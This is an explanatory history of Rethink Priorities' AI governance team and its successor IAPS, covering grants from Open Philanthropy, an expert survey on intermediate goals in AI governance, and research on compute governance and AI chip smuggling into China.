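# Rethink Priorities' AI Governance and Strategy Team, 2021–2023

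## How the team was funded and how its agenda changed

Rethink Priorities (RP) is a research organisation in the effective altruism movement, whose members try to work out where money and effort do the most good. Peter Wildeford and Marcus Davis founded it in 2018 as a six-month experiment, using $12,500 of their own money. In its early years it worked mainly on animal welfare. In 2021 it began to build an AI Governance and Strategy (AIGS) team, which in 2023 became the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank that now works mostly on AI and national security.

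The team belonged to RP's Longtermism department. Longtermism is the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority. The Global Priorities Institute worked with a stronger version, roughly that the most cost-effective ways to do good lie in influencing the very far future, thousands or even millions of years out. Longtermists pay close attention to transformative AI, meaning AI that would affect society on a scale comparable to the industrial revolution, because a change that large could end civilisation or set its course for a very long time.

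AI governance is the work of shaping the laws, company practices and international agreements under which people build and use AI. *A summary of current work in AI governance* separates strategy research, which sets high-level goals, from work on companies, work on governments and efforts to build up the field. People who lobby governments or advise companies need to know what to ask for. Strategy research is supposed to work that out, but by 2021 it had produced little guidance.

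### The commission from Open Philanthropy

That gap was a practical problem for funders. A foundation that wanted to reduce the risk from AI could pay for work on chip exports, on talks between the United States and China, or on safety practices inside AI companies. Any of these might help, and some might backfire. A funder needed some view of which aims were worth pursuing before it could sensibly compare individual grants.

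In July 2021 Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker since renamed Coefficient Giving, recommended a $612,185 contract with RP for projects on AI governance. It said the results might help inform its own strategy for AI policy grants. Luke Muehlhauser investigated the grant. Open Philanthropy updated the amount in March 2022, so the original sum may have been different.

Open Philanthropy then recommended a much larger grant of $2,728,319 over two years for RP to expand its research on AI governance, this time without mentioning its own grantmaking strategy. This grant's date, March 2022, comes from the record of Open Philanthropy's next award, $154,801 for research focused on hardware security features. The three grants total just under $3.5 million.

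In November 2021, Rethink Priorities (2021) put the average cost of a new researcher at about $130,000 a year, including benefits, taxes and operations support. At that rate, the first contract would pay for a little under five years of one researcher's time, and the two-year grant would pay for ten or eleven people for its full term. The team had 12 people in late 2022 and 11 in June 2023. The comparison is rough because some of the 12 were fellows or contractors and other donors may have contributed, but it suggests that Open Philanthropy could have covered most of the team's cost by itself.

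### Choosing questions for a client

In its November 2021 plans, RP said it was hiring a team "to inform the strategy of Open Philanthropy". Its main longtermist goal for 2022 was to have permanent researchers and rotating fellows work on AI governance projects for that funder. It published no list of topics. Michael Aird, later a co-leader of the team, had circulated a research agenda on politics and security in October 2021, but this was an early personal draft and not mainly about AI.

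A year later the arrangement was looser. Rethink Priorities (2022) described the team's priorities as a mix of what Open Philanthropy wanted, what other key stakeholders wanted and what the staff thought mattered most. The post gives no rule for settling conflicts between the three. The team's survey of people knowledgeable about AI governance reflected this mix. Muehlhauser, who had investigated the original contract, helped develop the survey, and RP hoped the results would influence Open Philanthropy's grants.

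There are good reasons to choose questions this way. Research organisations often write long reports that no one uses, and a client with grants to make is a decent protection against that. RP had recent evidence that it sometimes wrote such reports itself. In 2021 it interviewed the people it hoped to serve, across all its causes, and concluded that it had improved at least one important decision for about half of them. For a quarter it was too early to tell, and for the remaining quarter it had not yet been useful in the way it had hoped. Some interviewees complained that RP spent a lot of time on analysis that turned out not to bear on any particular decision.

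RP's leaders also saw a weakness in this arrangement, warning in 2022 that the organisation often relied on very few donors, and for some projects on only one. If that donor withdrew, RP would need new money fast, and if it stayed but never changed its mind in response to the research, the work might achieve little. By the time they wrote, RP's other longtermist team had already lost a major funder. That team had set itself up largely to work with the FTX Future Fund, looking for projects that could absorb hundreds of millions of dollars a year. When the fund disappeared in November 2022, the team had to look for other funders and possibly another purpose. The AIGS team also depended on one funder, but that funder had not withdrawn.

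### Why so much stayed unpublished

Much of what the team wrote in 2022 never became public. RP said this was mainly because some findings were information hazards (true information that could cause harm if it spread), and other pieces were written quickly for a specific purpose and weren't worth the time to rework for a wider audience. It also cited confidentiality, and said that consultancy work had left it with a backlog of reports it did want to publish.

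Outsiders cannot judge how often the first reason applied. The second is an ordinary trade-off between tidying up old memos and writing new ones. To save time, a commenter on the 2022 post suggested publishing a short summary with a link to the report as it stood, except where the content was hazardous. RP had no such general practice for the AIGS team. In June 2023 the team still described much of its work as nonpublic, though it would consider sharing pieces on request.

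Leaving work unpublished was common in the field. *A summary of current work in AI governance* warns that this makes the extent of strategy research hard to see. The AIGS team's public reports are therefore a biased sample of its work. They cover more of what it wrote for a wide readership than of the advice Open Philanthropy first hired it to give, so outsiders could not tell if that advice was poor.

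### The agenda at the end of 2022

The list of ongoing projects that RP published in late 2022 gives the first real view of the team's agenda, which was broad for a dozen people. Much of it aimed at strategic clarity, the field's term for knowing which goals, if achieved, would make a good outcome from advanced AI more likely. Besides the survey, staff were trying to picture the years leading up to transformative AI and to draw economic and policy implications from what technical people expected. They were also preparing a report on how AI technologies spread between developers, how this affected races between them, and what anyone could do about it.

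Other projects were closer to policy. The team was studying whether AI safety agreements that included both the United States and China were achievable, and how to monitor or restrict possession of AI chips. It was also writing a report, "Defense in Depth against Catastrophic AI Incidents", with a toolkit of 15 to 20 measures for companies and policymakers who had no particular interest in longtermism.

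The team also supported the wider field. It ran the Long-term AI Strategy Retreat, where about 35 researchers and practitioners compared their views on around 30 strategic questions, and it advised Epoch, then a new organisation that forecasts the development of AI. RP counted the training of its fellows as part of what its funding achieved, since they might go on to do better work elsewhere. The Longtermism department grew from three people to 19 during 2022 and said it was not notably short of funds that year.

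### Four workstreams in June 2023

By the following summer the team had narrowed its agenda and reorganised around it. Aird described the new structure in an overview for Rethink Priorities (2023). He warned that he had written it quickly, had left out most of the reasoning, and did not speak for everyone on the team. The team now had 11 staff and four workstreams of one to three people each. Most of the workstreams had only started that spring.

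The compute governance workstream had two researchers and was hiring a third. Compute is the computing power, mostly from specialised chips, that developers use to train and run AI models. Compute governance means using control over compute, or knowledge of who has it, to shape what developers do. The researchers aimed to strengthen the young field's empirical and theoretical basis and turn its ideas into concrete proposals. They first studied the effects of US export controls on advanced chips for China, and which changes to those controls would be feasible and useful. Oliver Guest, the only researcher in the China workstream, covered relations between China and the West over AI, as well as developments inside China, for decision-makers worried about catastrophic risks.

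Three people worked on lab governance, looking for measures that the leading AI companies could adopt to make a catastrophe less likely. They planned to write each recommendation in tiers, with a basic version that a company could adopt at once and more expensive versions, which gave more assurance, for when the risk passed some threshold. The team expected to issue new recommendations every two to four weeks from mid-August 2023, and was working on reports about safety culture, isolating digital systems, and monitoring models after release and shutting them down safely. Patrick Levermore was separately assessing AI safety bounties, which pay members of the public who find safety problems in existing AI systems, much as software companies pay people who report security holes.

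The fourth workstream, on US regulations, also had three people. It planned to spend its first three months advising contacts at think tanks, technical organisations and government institutions who were already well placed to influence policy, and to build up its own connections later. The most visible related project was AIPolicyIdeas.com, a database of policy proposals that the US government could carry out in the near or medium term. Abi Olvera, a contractor and former fellow, developed the database, which gathers ideas from many sources. In a notice listed alongside Rethink Priorities' *Project proposal* for a scenario analysis group, RP recommended it to practitioners who wanted to review high-impact, feasible ideas quickly and to researchers looking for gaps.

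In late 2022 the team planned for that database to record each proposal's expected impact, how it could be implemented, and how much consensus it had "within longtermist circles". The June 2023 description lists feasibility instead of consensus. This small change makes the database more suited to a congressional aide, who wants to know whether a proposal can pass, than to a grantmaker inside the movement, who might well want to know what other longtermists think of it.

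### The reasons for the change

Aird listed the reasons as lessons from the months since October 2022. He wrote that a huge amount had happened in AI and its governance in that time. (OpenAI had released ChatGPT that November.) Governments and the public had become more excited and more worried about AI than people had expected, so he thought the team should give governments somewhat more attention and companies somewhat less. Major domestic legislation now looked possible, whereas the team had previously thought mostly about national security policy. Many policy windows had opened, meaning periods when officials are ready to act and want proposals. Events were also moving so fast that research on broad strategy went out of date sooner.

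To fit its new agenda, the team planned to run shorter projects, publish big reports in pieces, and normally have each person work on one major project at a time. It also planned to do somewhat more advocacy for particular proposals, while still spending more effort on working out which proposals were best. To advocate effectively, it needed to become known to people who influenced AI policy but had never heard of RP.

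The argument from policy windows is the better of the two main ones. If a government is going to adopt something this year, a decent proposal now is worth more than an excellent one in two years. The argument from speed is weaker than it looks, because concrete policy research goes out of date too. An analysis of export controls can lose much of its value on the day the government rewrites the rules. The speed of events is instead a reason to keep papers short, whatever their subject, since less work is lost when a short paper goes out of date.

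Both arguments also assume that the team already knew roughly which direction was good. Open Philanthropy had paid for the first research because it was unsure which direction that was. The survey of experts was finished by June 2023, and Aird listed it among the team's completed work, but he did not claim that it or anything else had settled the strategic questions. The shift was a bet that existing knowledge was good enough to act on while officials were listening. That may well have been right, but the overview is too brief to show how the team weighed it.

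The break was limited. Aird called most of the changes small or moderate, and said that the team might shift back towards strategy once it had more expertise or if fewer windows of opportunity were open. Several of the June 2023 projects (the bounty study, the policy database, the work on chips and on agreements with China) had been on the list six months earlier. One researcher was still investigating how likely governments were to become involved in developing advanced AI, which is a strategic question.

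The team's conclusions could now reach officials, companies and other think tanks, and it no longer depended so heavily on whether one foundation found them persuasive. But it had less time for questions that take longer to answer. A group with projects of a few weeks each and policymakers waiting for answers will find it hard to reconsider whether it is working on the right thing. Neither the attempt to think through the approach to transformative AI nor the "Defense in Depth" report appears in the June 2023 list, although Aird noted that the list was incomplete.

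### A new name under the same roof

Later in 2023 the team became IAPS. In *Introducing the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy*, IAPS promised research driven by its own agendas alongside quick briefings for decision-makers, and said it would take no money from for-profit organisations. It had three teams: AI regulation, compute governance, and international governance and China. Lab governance, a workstream with three people in June, was no longer among them. The announcement still refers to work outside "the above four areas", possibly because an earlier draft included lab governance.

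The legal change was smaller than the new name suggests. RP announced the institute's launch in *Introducing the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy* and remained its fiscal sponsor. A fiscal sponsor is an established charity that lends its legal status to a project, so that the project can receive donations and employ people without registering as a charity itself. IAPS states on its governance page that RP's operations department meets its operational needs and that it answers to RP's board of directors. IAPS therefore had its own public identity and chose its own research, but the board of RP, an organisation best known for other causes, kept final authority over it.

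Wildeford, who had founded and run RP with Davis, also co-founded IAPS. When Davis became RP's sole chief executive, RP said that Wildeford would stay on for AI projects and continue advising what it called "the RP-sponsored think tank".

Open Philanthropy also remained the main funder, and now gave for general running costs. It recommended $2,916,898 to IAPS for salaries and operations, including the development of its researchers. That award was made in January 2024, according to the page for the next grant, an additional $828,049 for the same purposes (Open Philanthropy, 2024). The two grants total about $3.7 million, slightly more than the three earlier awards to RP combined. General support lets the recipient choose its questions, which the 2021 contract had not really done. IAPS has since had other donors. Longterm Wiki's *Grant* record, compiled from other sources, lists $572,000 in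 2025 from Jaan Tallinn through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, including $300,000 in matching pledges. It lists RP as the charity that received the money.

### Where the two organisations stand in late 2026

RP was still sponsoring IAPS at the end of 2025 but was preparing to spin it out. In his review of RP's year, Davis (2025) counted the institute among nine projects that RP supported and wrote that its "upcoming spin-out" was already making extra work for RP's operations staff. Rethink Priorities' *Benefits and Perks* (2025), a staff document last updated that December, still described RP as legally supporting IAPS. It is unclear whether the separation has since happened. The governance page still describes the old arrangement, but it is undated, so it does not establish whether that arrangement remains in place in late 2026.

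The institute has since grown considerably. IAPS (2025) listed eight major reports for the year, ten new staff, and a fellowship that drew more than 5,600 applicants for 29 places. Its new executive director, Jenny Marron, came from outside the effective altruism world's usual research posts, having worked at the White House National Security Council and the State Department (IAPS, *The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy Appoints Jenny Marron*). Wildeford became chief strategy officer, and Zoe Williams, from the old lab-governance workstream, became managing director.

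Its current programme, set out in IAPS's *Securing a Positive Future in a World With Powerful AI*, has three parts. Frontier security covers AI-related threats to national defence and security, including the effect of autonomous systems on the balance between cyber attack and defence. Compute policy continues the work on export controls and mechanisms built into chips. International strategy covers competition between the United States and China and government bodies such as the AI safety institutes. The team's language has changed along with its audience. In June 2023 its stated purpose was to reduce "catastrophic risks" from AI. The launch statement later that year mentioned only "risks", and IAPS now offers to help policymakers and industry leaders protect innovation while dealing with high-magnitude risks and opportunities. Some of this change surely reflects how people talk in Washington,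 but it is hard to tell from the outside how much reflects a change of aim.

RP has started to rebuild the AI work it gave away. Davis announced a new AI Strategy team among the plans for 2026. RP estimated that it would spend $25,000 on the team in 2025, had $15,000 in hand, and could use another $525,000, so most of the budget still had to be raised. In *AI Strategy Team Lead*, a job advertisement with a 2026 deadline, RP sought someone to set the team up from nothing, raise money for it, and look for neglected opportunities to reduce existential risk. The new team is to study the whole field, find the gaps, and help funders and others decide what to do under deep uncertainty. That is close to the job for which Open Philanthropy hired RP in 2021.

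## The survey of AI governance experts

Luke Muehlhauser, who led Open Philanthropy's grantmaking on AI governance, often could not tell what to fund. In Open Philanthropy's *Our AI governance grantmaking so far* (2020), he wrote that for many of the goals people proposed, he was unsure whether achieving them would make the long-run future better or worse. He called this "sign uncertainty", and it can undermine the case for a grant. If reaching a goal has a 60% chance of doing ten units of good and a 40% chance of doing ten units of harm, its expected value is two units, before allowing for the chance that the project fails. That is a fifth of what it would be if the goal were certain to do good.

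In 2021 Muehlhauser said that a lack of strategic clarity was one of the main bottlenecks in his work. He had spent hundreds of hours discussing possible aims with veterans of the field and had found very little consensus, even on whether slower AI progress would make a catastrophe less likely. A surprised reader replied that hardly anyone seemed to have tried basic steps such as listing plausible goals. Muehlhauser answered that people disagreed even on whether to make governments generally smarter about AI policy, though some of the doubters thought this unimportant rather than harmful.

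### What Räuker and Aird asked

Max Räuker and Michael Aird of the AIGS team compiled a list of intermediate goals in AI governance and surveyed people about it. Open Philanthropy commissioned the survey. In October and November 2022 they sent it to 229 people they had reason to believe were knowledgeable about AI governance from a longtermist point of view, and 107 (47%) responded. They announced the survey the following March in *Survey on intermediate goals in AI governance*, under their forum names, as MichaelA and MaxRa (2023).

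They asked each respondent for a "theory of victory", meaning the main high-level plan the respondent would propose for getting through the development and deployment of transformative AI to lasting good outcomes. They then asked how the respondent would feel about funding for each of 53 "intermediate goals", and which other goals belonged on the list. The last two questions were about the risk of an existential catastrophe from AI (human extinction, or some other permanent ruin of humanity's prospects) and the likely date of transformative AI.

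Rethink Priorities defined an intermediate goal as one that is more specific and actionable than "reduce existential AI accident risk" but less so than any particular intervention. Its examples, from global health and development, were to "improve literacy rates in Sub-Saharan Africa" and to develop better or cheaper malaria vaccines. A grant to a named laboratory for a named vaccine would be too specific. Intermediate goals suit a funder, who can choose a few and then look for people to pursue them.

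Aird explained the funding question in a June 2023 interview, Hear This Idea's *Michael Aird on Strategies for Reducing AI Existential Risk*. Respondents rated how excited or worried they would be, from −3 to +3, if Open Philanthropy spent $5 million a year on a goal for at least five years. They were to assume it would spend the money about as sensibly as usual, but not to treat its interest as evidence that the goal was good. They also rated each answer's robustness, meaning how likely it was to change with a fair amount of further research or debate.

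Räuker and Aird included some goals they expected to score badly, because people were already pursuing them and might want to know what others thought. They mostly left out forecasting, and they left out field-building, which Aird considered too diffuse and too obviously valuable to need a survey. The scores therefore don't show how the listed goals compare with those left out.

### A report that was only partly public

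The March 2023 announcement contained no results. Räuker and Aird put those in separate documents in an online folder, which readers could ask to see. They told readers to follow a policy on sharing the contents. A commenter asked why the summary wasn't in the post, and another pointed out that the report had a section explaining why.

By 24 July 2023 Aird had opened the folder to anyone with the link. He wrote that his view of the risks and benefits had changed, and that the team had also apparently reached the limit on how many people it could share a folder with individually. The sharing policy stayed in force. Rethink Priorities' own web page still has instructions to request access.

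Aird said he had approved every request, generally within a day, so the restriction probably kept out few interested people. But it made the findings awkward to cite or dispute in public, which matters for a survey meant to help a field find out where it agrees. Aird eased this problem by describing many of the results, sometimes approximately, in the *Hear This Idea* interview.

### What the respondents favoured

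Aird named five goals as the ones that excited respondents most:

- more security and monitoring for very large clusters of AI chips, worldwide
- a stronger belief among people at the top AI companies in democracies that advanced AI poses grave risks
- more US or UK government spending on security features in AI chips
- better coordination among the few leading companies
- a lower chance of conflict between great powers

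The top 15 or so goals also included research on making AI systems reliable and understandable, legal liability for harm caused by AI products, and more caution about publishing AI research. Respondents disliked the idea of more US or UK spending on general AI research and development. Many of the other unpopular goals seemed irrelevant to existential risk or would have sped up AI.

The enthusiasm for chips and computing clusters stood out to Aird. One interviewer wondered whether news such as the CHIPS Act, a US law to support domestic chipmaking, explained it. Aird thought the news was probably not the main reason. People at a fairly closed conference of AI strategists in September, a month before the United States imposed its export controls, had already been keen on such work. He was more surprised by the support for advocacy inside companies and governments, which the field had long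 considered very risky.

Aird drew on both the survey and his own knowledge of the field to describe several theories of victory that had wide support. In one, an international regime monitors AI development and enforces limits on it, much as treaties and inspectors do for nuclear weapons. In another, the United States and its allies enforce the limits. In a third, the leading companies restrain themselves and turn their best practices into regulation. In a fourth, a single company builds an AI just capable enough to help end the period of greatest danger. In the last, humanity muddles through with many overlapping precautions. Aird did not say how many respondents chose each theory.

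Aird said that the people he and a colleague had surveyed (evidently this group) gave a 50% chance of transformative AI by roughly 2042. He put the equivalent date for mainstream machine-learning researchers at about 2060. Neither date deserves much trust as a forecast. *Scenario planning for AI x-risk* quotes a warning from the researchers behind a large survey of AI experts that their own respondents "are not accurate forecasters". Aird gave no survey figure for existential risk in the interview, and the 25% he mentioned was his own estimate.

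### How far to trust the answers

Aird thought that around 100 people worked professionally on AI governance because of existential risk, and another 300 on technical safety. If those figures are about right, the 229 invitations reached a large part of the community. But its members read each other's work, attend the same conferences and often depend on the same funders, so the 107 responses are much weaker evidence than 107 independent judgements would be. Some respondents were probably also commenting on the priorities of a foundation that paid them or might do so later.

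Surveys of this community often have the same weakness. *Big Picture AI Safety*, an interview study, acknowledged a selection bias because everyone interviewed already took existential risk from AI at least somewhat seriously. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* instead sampled from public lists, surveying 524 people who had published at major AI conferences. That gives a wider range of views, but few of those people would have spent much time on topics like the security of chip clusters. Räuker and Aird chose knowledge of the subject over independence, which was reasonable given their questions.

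More than half of the people invited did not respond. Aird thought respondents had spent several hours on the survey on average, so the busiest and least sympathetic people may well have skipped it. For example, if respondents gave a goal an average of +2 and the 122 people who didn't respond would have averaged 0, the average for everyone invited would be slightly under +1, a drop from moderate to slight excitement.

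The funding question also measured something narrower than whether a goal was good. A respondent might give a low score because they thought the goal was harmful, other funders already had it covered, or nobody competent could take the money. Aird thought that reducing great-power conflict was a decently robust goal, but probably offered little leverage because many people already wanted it and it was hard to do. A high score was conditional on the funder being careful. Aird warned that all of these goals would be worrying if people pursued them clumsily, and that a goal's value to a funder could differ from its value to someone choosing a career.

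The scores are also hard to interpret because respondents with different plans in mind rated the same goals. Aird recommended choosing a set of theories of victory, weighting them, and then working out which goals would help or harm each one. In his example, export controls on chips probably help a US-led regime but may damage an international one by raising tensions with China. Yet he and Räuker did not ask respondents to score the goals separately under each theory. An average of +1 could therefore mean mild approval from everyone, or strong approval from people with one plan and worry from people with another.

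Respondents disagreed considerably. Aird put the standard deviation of the excitement scores at 1.3 points. If the scores were roughly normally distributed, about one respondent in eight would have been worried about a goal that averaged +1, rather than neutral or excited. On average, respondents rated the robustness of their own answers around the middle of the scale, meaning that many thought further argument could change their answers.

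Räuker and Aird ran only one round, so they could report where people disagreed but not which disagreements would remain after a discussion. A second round could have tested this. Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues (2025) used two rounds in a study of European AI governance, following the Delphi method, in which experts answer again after seeing a summary of the others' answers.

According to Aird, nearly all the responses came after the October export controls but before the collapse of FTX, and all of them came before ChatGPT's release. He wrote on LessWrong that the situation had changed so much since the survey that readers might notice odd omissions. He expected a new survey to find more enthusiasm for making companies and governments more aware of the risks. He suggested a follow-up "in a year or two", but there is no sign that Rethink Priorities or IAPS ran one.

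### Polling people or reasoning backwards

A participant in a LessWrong discussion about how to work on AI governance rejected surveys as a way to find out which intermediate goals are valuable. This person argued that researchers should start from the end goal, such as not dying because of AI, and reason back to what would have to happen first. In this view, they should attack each other's ideas, identify the main barriers and gather information on the available options, in the hope of finding good goals nobody had thought of. The critic acknowledged that surveys can create common knowledge, meaning that people learn what others think and know that the others have learned it too.

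Räuker and Aird left room for new ideas by asking open questions before and after their list of goals. Respondents' suggestions included organisations to audit AI companies from outside, slower progress in AI capabilities, and better decisions by policymakers. Aird said that these were typically vaguer than the goals he and Räuker had supplied. Most of the specific thinking on the list therefore came from Räuker and Aird, and the respondents mainly rated it.

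Räuker and Aird also hoped to broaden the range of options that people could easily consider, help them decide how much to focus on each, and direct further research. A survey can do some of this. If a funder learns that many informed people think a goal is harmful, it has a reason to ask why, even if those people turn out to be wrong. Aird thought the field had become too attached to the idea that nobody could know what to do, and he saw the areas of agreement as close to a mandate for careful people to start.

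A LessWrong reader who was exploring AI governance called the list and the responses a valuable compilation of ideas, and recommended it to others new to the field. Aird replied that two training programmes had put the report on their reading lists, and described it as a second-level introduction to the subject. Serving as that introduction may be the report's most secure achievement, though it falls well short of settling which goals a foundation should fund, which was Muehlhauser's original problem.

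### A published survey and a later map

In the spring of 2023 the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation, ran a narrower survey about what companies trying to build artificial general intelligence should do. *New Survey*, by Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues, reports that 51 of the 92 experts invited from AI companies, universities and civil society responded. The survey presented 50 statements about practices such as commissioning outside audits or testing models for dangerous capabilities before release. On average, 85% of respondents agreed with each statement, and only 4.5% of all ratings expressed disagreement.

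GovAI's results probably differ from RP's largely because the surveys asked different kinds of questions. People readily agree that a company should have a plan for security incidents. When asked whether a foundation should spend at least $25 million on a goal, they start to consider how the money could do harm. Räuker and Aird also included goals they thought were bad, while GovAI listed practices that sounded sensible.

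GovAI was far more open about its survey. It published the full results in *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (2023) and released its analysis plan, code and rating data. It also named the 33 participants who agreed to be named, including Muehlhauser. Schuett and colleagues had also picked their experts by hand, so their survey had a selection problem too, but outsiders can look at the names and judge how serious it is.

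IAPS returned to the strategic question after the team's 2023 turn towards concrete policy, this time through argument rather than a survey. *Strategic Visions in AI Governance*, by Delaney, Kostylew and colleagues, sets out nine high-level approaches to a world with powerful AI. It considers how feasible each is and how each would deal with takeover by misaligned AI, wars arising from competition over AI, and the concentration of power in a small group. IAPS's summary is undated, but it was published close to an analysis of new US licensing rules for Nvidia's H200 chips, which suggests early 2026.

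Delaney and colleagues asked how desirable each policy objective would be under each vision, a connection missing from the survey. They concluded that better cybersecurity at AI developers is desirable under almost all the visions. A larger American lead over China looks less valuable under visions meant to preserve an international balance of power. They also listed the factual questions on which the visions differ, such as how fast AI will progress and how much it will change the balance between states.

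This is much closer to what the LessWrong critic wanted. It has also taken on some of the survey's teaching role, since BlueDot Impact assigns it as reading in *Visions of Victory*, a unit in an online course on AI governance. The ratings of the nine visions are the subjective judgements of four people at one institute, so they are a weaker measure of opinion than 107 responses would be. But a reader who disagrees with a rating can trace it to a claim about the world and dispute that claim, which isn't possible with an average score.

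## Research on computing power and China

Monitoring very large clusters of chips and building security features into chips were among the goals that most excited the survey's respondents. Chips are an appealing target for policy because few companies can make them. An algorithm can be emailed abroad, but training an advanced model also takes thousands of specialised processors. Nvidia, an American company, designs most of the ones on sale, and TSMC makes them in Taiwan.

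On 7 October 2022 the US government restricted exports to China of chips at least about as capable as Nvidia's A100. The rule set thresholds for computing speed and for interconnect, the rate at which chips exchange data with each other. Nvidia responded by selling China the A800 and H800, which had slower interconnect but were otherwise much the same. China became the main test of whether a government could decide who gets compute, so the AIGS team studied compute and China together.

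### How GPT-3 spread

Ben Cottier did the groundwork in 2022, mostly as a fellow at Rethink Priorities (RP). In RP's *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, he examined nine models, including GPT-3, which OpenAI had published in May 2020. He classed seven as "GPT-3-like", meaning that they were similar to GPT-3 in design and purpose, took at least 10²³ operations to train, and performed about as well or better.

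Cottier considered four ways such a model could spread. A developer could publish it openly. Someone else could replicate it, which he defined as training the same architecture from scratch and getting within 2% of its performance. Researchers could make a small change to a known method and get a model as good or better. Or two groups could have the same idea independently. He left out theft and leaks because they didn't seem to have mattered so far.

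DeepMind had a better model, Gopher, within seven months of GPT-3. Meta published OPT-175B, the first successful deliberate replication, after 23 months. Cottier estimated that the compute for GPT-3's final training run cost $12 million, or $49 million with all the experiments and false starts. Meta's equivalent figures were $1.7 million and $6 million. In an average project, compute cost about 16 times as much as labour. Cottier concluded that access to compute had been the main obstacle, followed by engineering expertise.

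Compute kept out universities and small groups, but not rich competitors. Google and DeepMind already had the chips and the engineers. In Cottier's view, they hadn't known that simply making language models bigger would work so well until OpenAI revealed it by publishing. China's technology companies are also rich, and had recently ordered $5 billion of Nvidia chips. Compute is scarce for them mainly because the US government restricts their access to it.

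The compute needed to build a given model also gets cheaper quickly. Its total cost fell about eightfold in two years, thanks to better chips and the code and methods that other developers had published. Controls on compute can therefore delay access to an existing capability, but they are better at restricting access to the newest and most expensive models.

Cottier acknowledged that he had generalised from a few cases in one field, that many of his estimates spanned a factor of ten, and that much of his advice rested on argument and intuition. His cost estimates are now of historical interest only. The best-known test of his findings since then is DeepSeek, a Chinese company whose models caught up with leading American ones faster than many people in Washington had expected. CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* credits the company with genuine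 technical breakthroughs, but also attributes its success partly to failures in how the United States first implemented its export controls. Cottier's study would lead one to expect roughly this from a company with good engineers and enough chips.

### Two ways to smuggle a chip

If a lack of compute is the barrier, smuggled chips could weaken it. In *AI chip smuggling into China*, Grunewald and Aird (2023) asked how many advanced chips people linked to the Chinese state could smuggle in 2025 if they aimed for large quantities and the United States took no new countermeasures. They thought the number for 2023 was only in the hundreds. They roughly defined "large-scale" as 25,000 chips a year, about the number OpenAI reportedly used to train GPT-4.

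The basic route was to buy chips in a country that required no export licence, relabel them as something innocuous, and send them on to China, probably by air. Grunewald and Aird listed ten likely countries, including Malaysia, Singapore, Vietnam and the United Arab Emirates. They expected buying the chips to be harder than moving them, because there are so few sellers. US enforcement was thin. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which polices exports for the Commerce Department, had nine export control officers abroad, and the one in Singapore also covered Indonesia, Malaysia, the Philippines, Thailand and Vietnam.

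They worked out two schemes in detail. In one, shell companies place small orders with many Nvidia distributors. In the other, smugglers set up real cloud-computing companies as fronts, order in bulk from Nvidia or from server manufacturers, keep some chips running for genuine customers, and send the rest to China. The estimate for the second scheme has four inputs, each with a 95% range:

- 2 fronts operating at any time (0.4 to 14)
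- 8,000 chips bought by each front per year (1,000 to 60,000)
- 80% of those chips diverted to China (40% to 99%)
- 2% of the diverted chips lost on the way (0.1% to 12%)

Multiplying the central figures gives 2 × 8,000 × 0.80 × 0.98, or about 12,500 chips. Grunewald and Aird reported 14,000, with a range from 900 to 210,000. Their figure is probably higher because they simulated the whole ranges. The middle of "0.4 to 14" on a logarithmic scale is about 2.4, so using 2 gives a lower result.

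The shell-company estimate is harder to reconcile with its stated assumptions. They assumed that the number of distributors would grow from 21 by a factor of 1.7, and that 60% of them would sell to shell companies. Three shell companies would each buy 100 chips a year from each of those distributors, and 2% of the chips would go missing. That comes to about 6,300 chips, but they reported 1,500 and did not explain the difference. Their simulation may include a step they didn't describe. If this is an error, it matters less because their range for this scheme was 10 to 190,000 chips.

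Their overall median estimate was 5,500 smuggled chips in 2025, with a 95% range from 150 to 200,000 and about a 20% chance of exceeding 25,000. This is well below the 14,000 for cloud fronts, partly because they sensed that smuggling is harder in practice than it looks. The mean is much higher than the median, at nearly 30,000 chips, because they used a lognormal distribution, which has a long upper tail.

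### The countermeasures they proposed

Grunewald and Aird were confident about two of their six recommendations, which came from a private memo that Grunewald had written with Tim Fist of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. One was that Congress should give BIS more money, perhaps $50 million on top of its $191 million budget. The other was that BIS should keep a registry of exported AI chips, recording each chip's serial number, user and location.

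With a registry, inspectors could ask to see a random sample of chips. Fist calculated that checking 500 chips out of a million would give 90% confidence that nobody had diverted 10,000 of them. That level of confidence requires only about 230 random checks, which would have a 90% chance of selecting at least one missing chip if 1% were missing. With 500 checks, the chance would be over 99%.

The other four ideas were more tentative: stricter checks on buyers, licences for exports to the likely transit countries, a joint programme across US agencies, and support for Southeast Asian governments to verify who was using the chips. Grunewald and Aird thought all six together would cut the chance of large-scale smuggling from one in five to one in twenty or less.

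### How the forecast held up

The estimate was much too low. Grunewald returned to the question with Fist in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025). Epoch AI, the forecasting group that the AIGS team had once advised, made its own estimate in *Diversion and resale* (2026).

| Estimate | Year covered | Central figure (chips) | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grunewald and Aird | 2025, if smugglers aimed high | 5,500 | 150 to 200,000 (95%) |
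| Grunewald and Fist | 2024 | 140,000 | 20,000 to 800,000 (90%) |
| Epoch AI | 2024 | 169,000 | 66,000 to 440,000 (90%) |
| Epoch AI | 2025 | 280,000 | 110,000 to 751,000 (90%) |

Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China through the end of 2025, roughly a third of China's total AI compute. The H100 is the Nvidia chip that followed the A100. Epoch's central figure for 2025 is about 50 times the 2023 median and above the top of the 2023 range.

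The later estimates are also uncertain. Epoch guessed that about a quarter of diversion had come to light. Its model of the resale market draws heavily on Grunewald and Fist's work, and Grunewald commented on its draft, so the agreement between the two estimates is weaker evidence than it appears. But the cases Epoch collected from indictments and press reports, most still unproven, already total about 157,000 chips over 2024 and 2025.

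The largest case concerns Supermicro, an American server manufacturer. Police arrested its co-founder and two colleagues in March 2026, and prosecutors allege that they diverted servers worth $2.5 billion through Taiwan and Southeast Asia. BISI's *AI Chip Smuggling* reports that they allegedly used false documents and dummy equipment to pass audits. Days later the authorities arrested three more people over an order for 750 servers worth about $170 million.

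Another alleged case closely resembles the cloud fronts that Grunewald and Aird described in 2023. Bloomberg reported that Megaspeed, a cloud provider in Singapore, had tens of thousands fewer chips in its data centres than it had imported. Epoch estimated the gap at 50,000. If that is right, the gap at this one company is more than three times what Grunewald and Aird expected from the whole scheme. They described the method well, but they underestimated the size of the orders and were wrong to lower their estimate to allow for practical difficulties.

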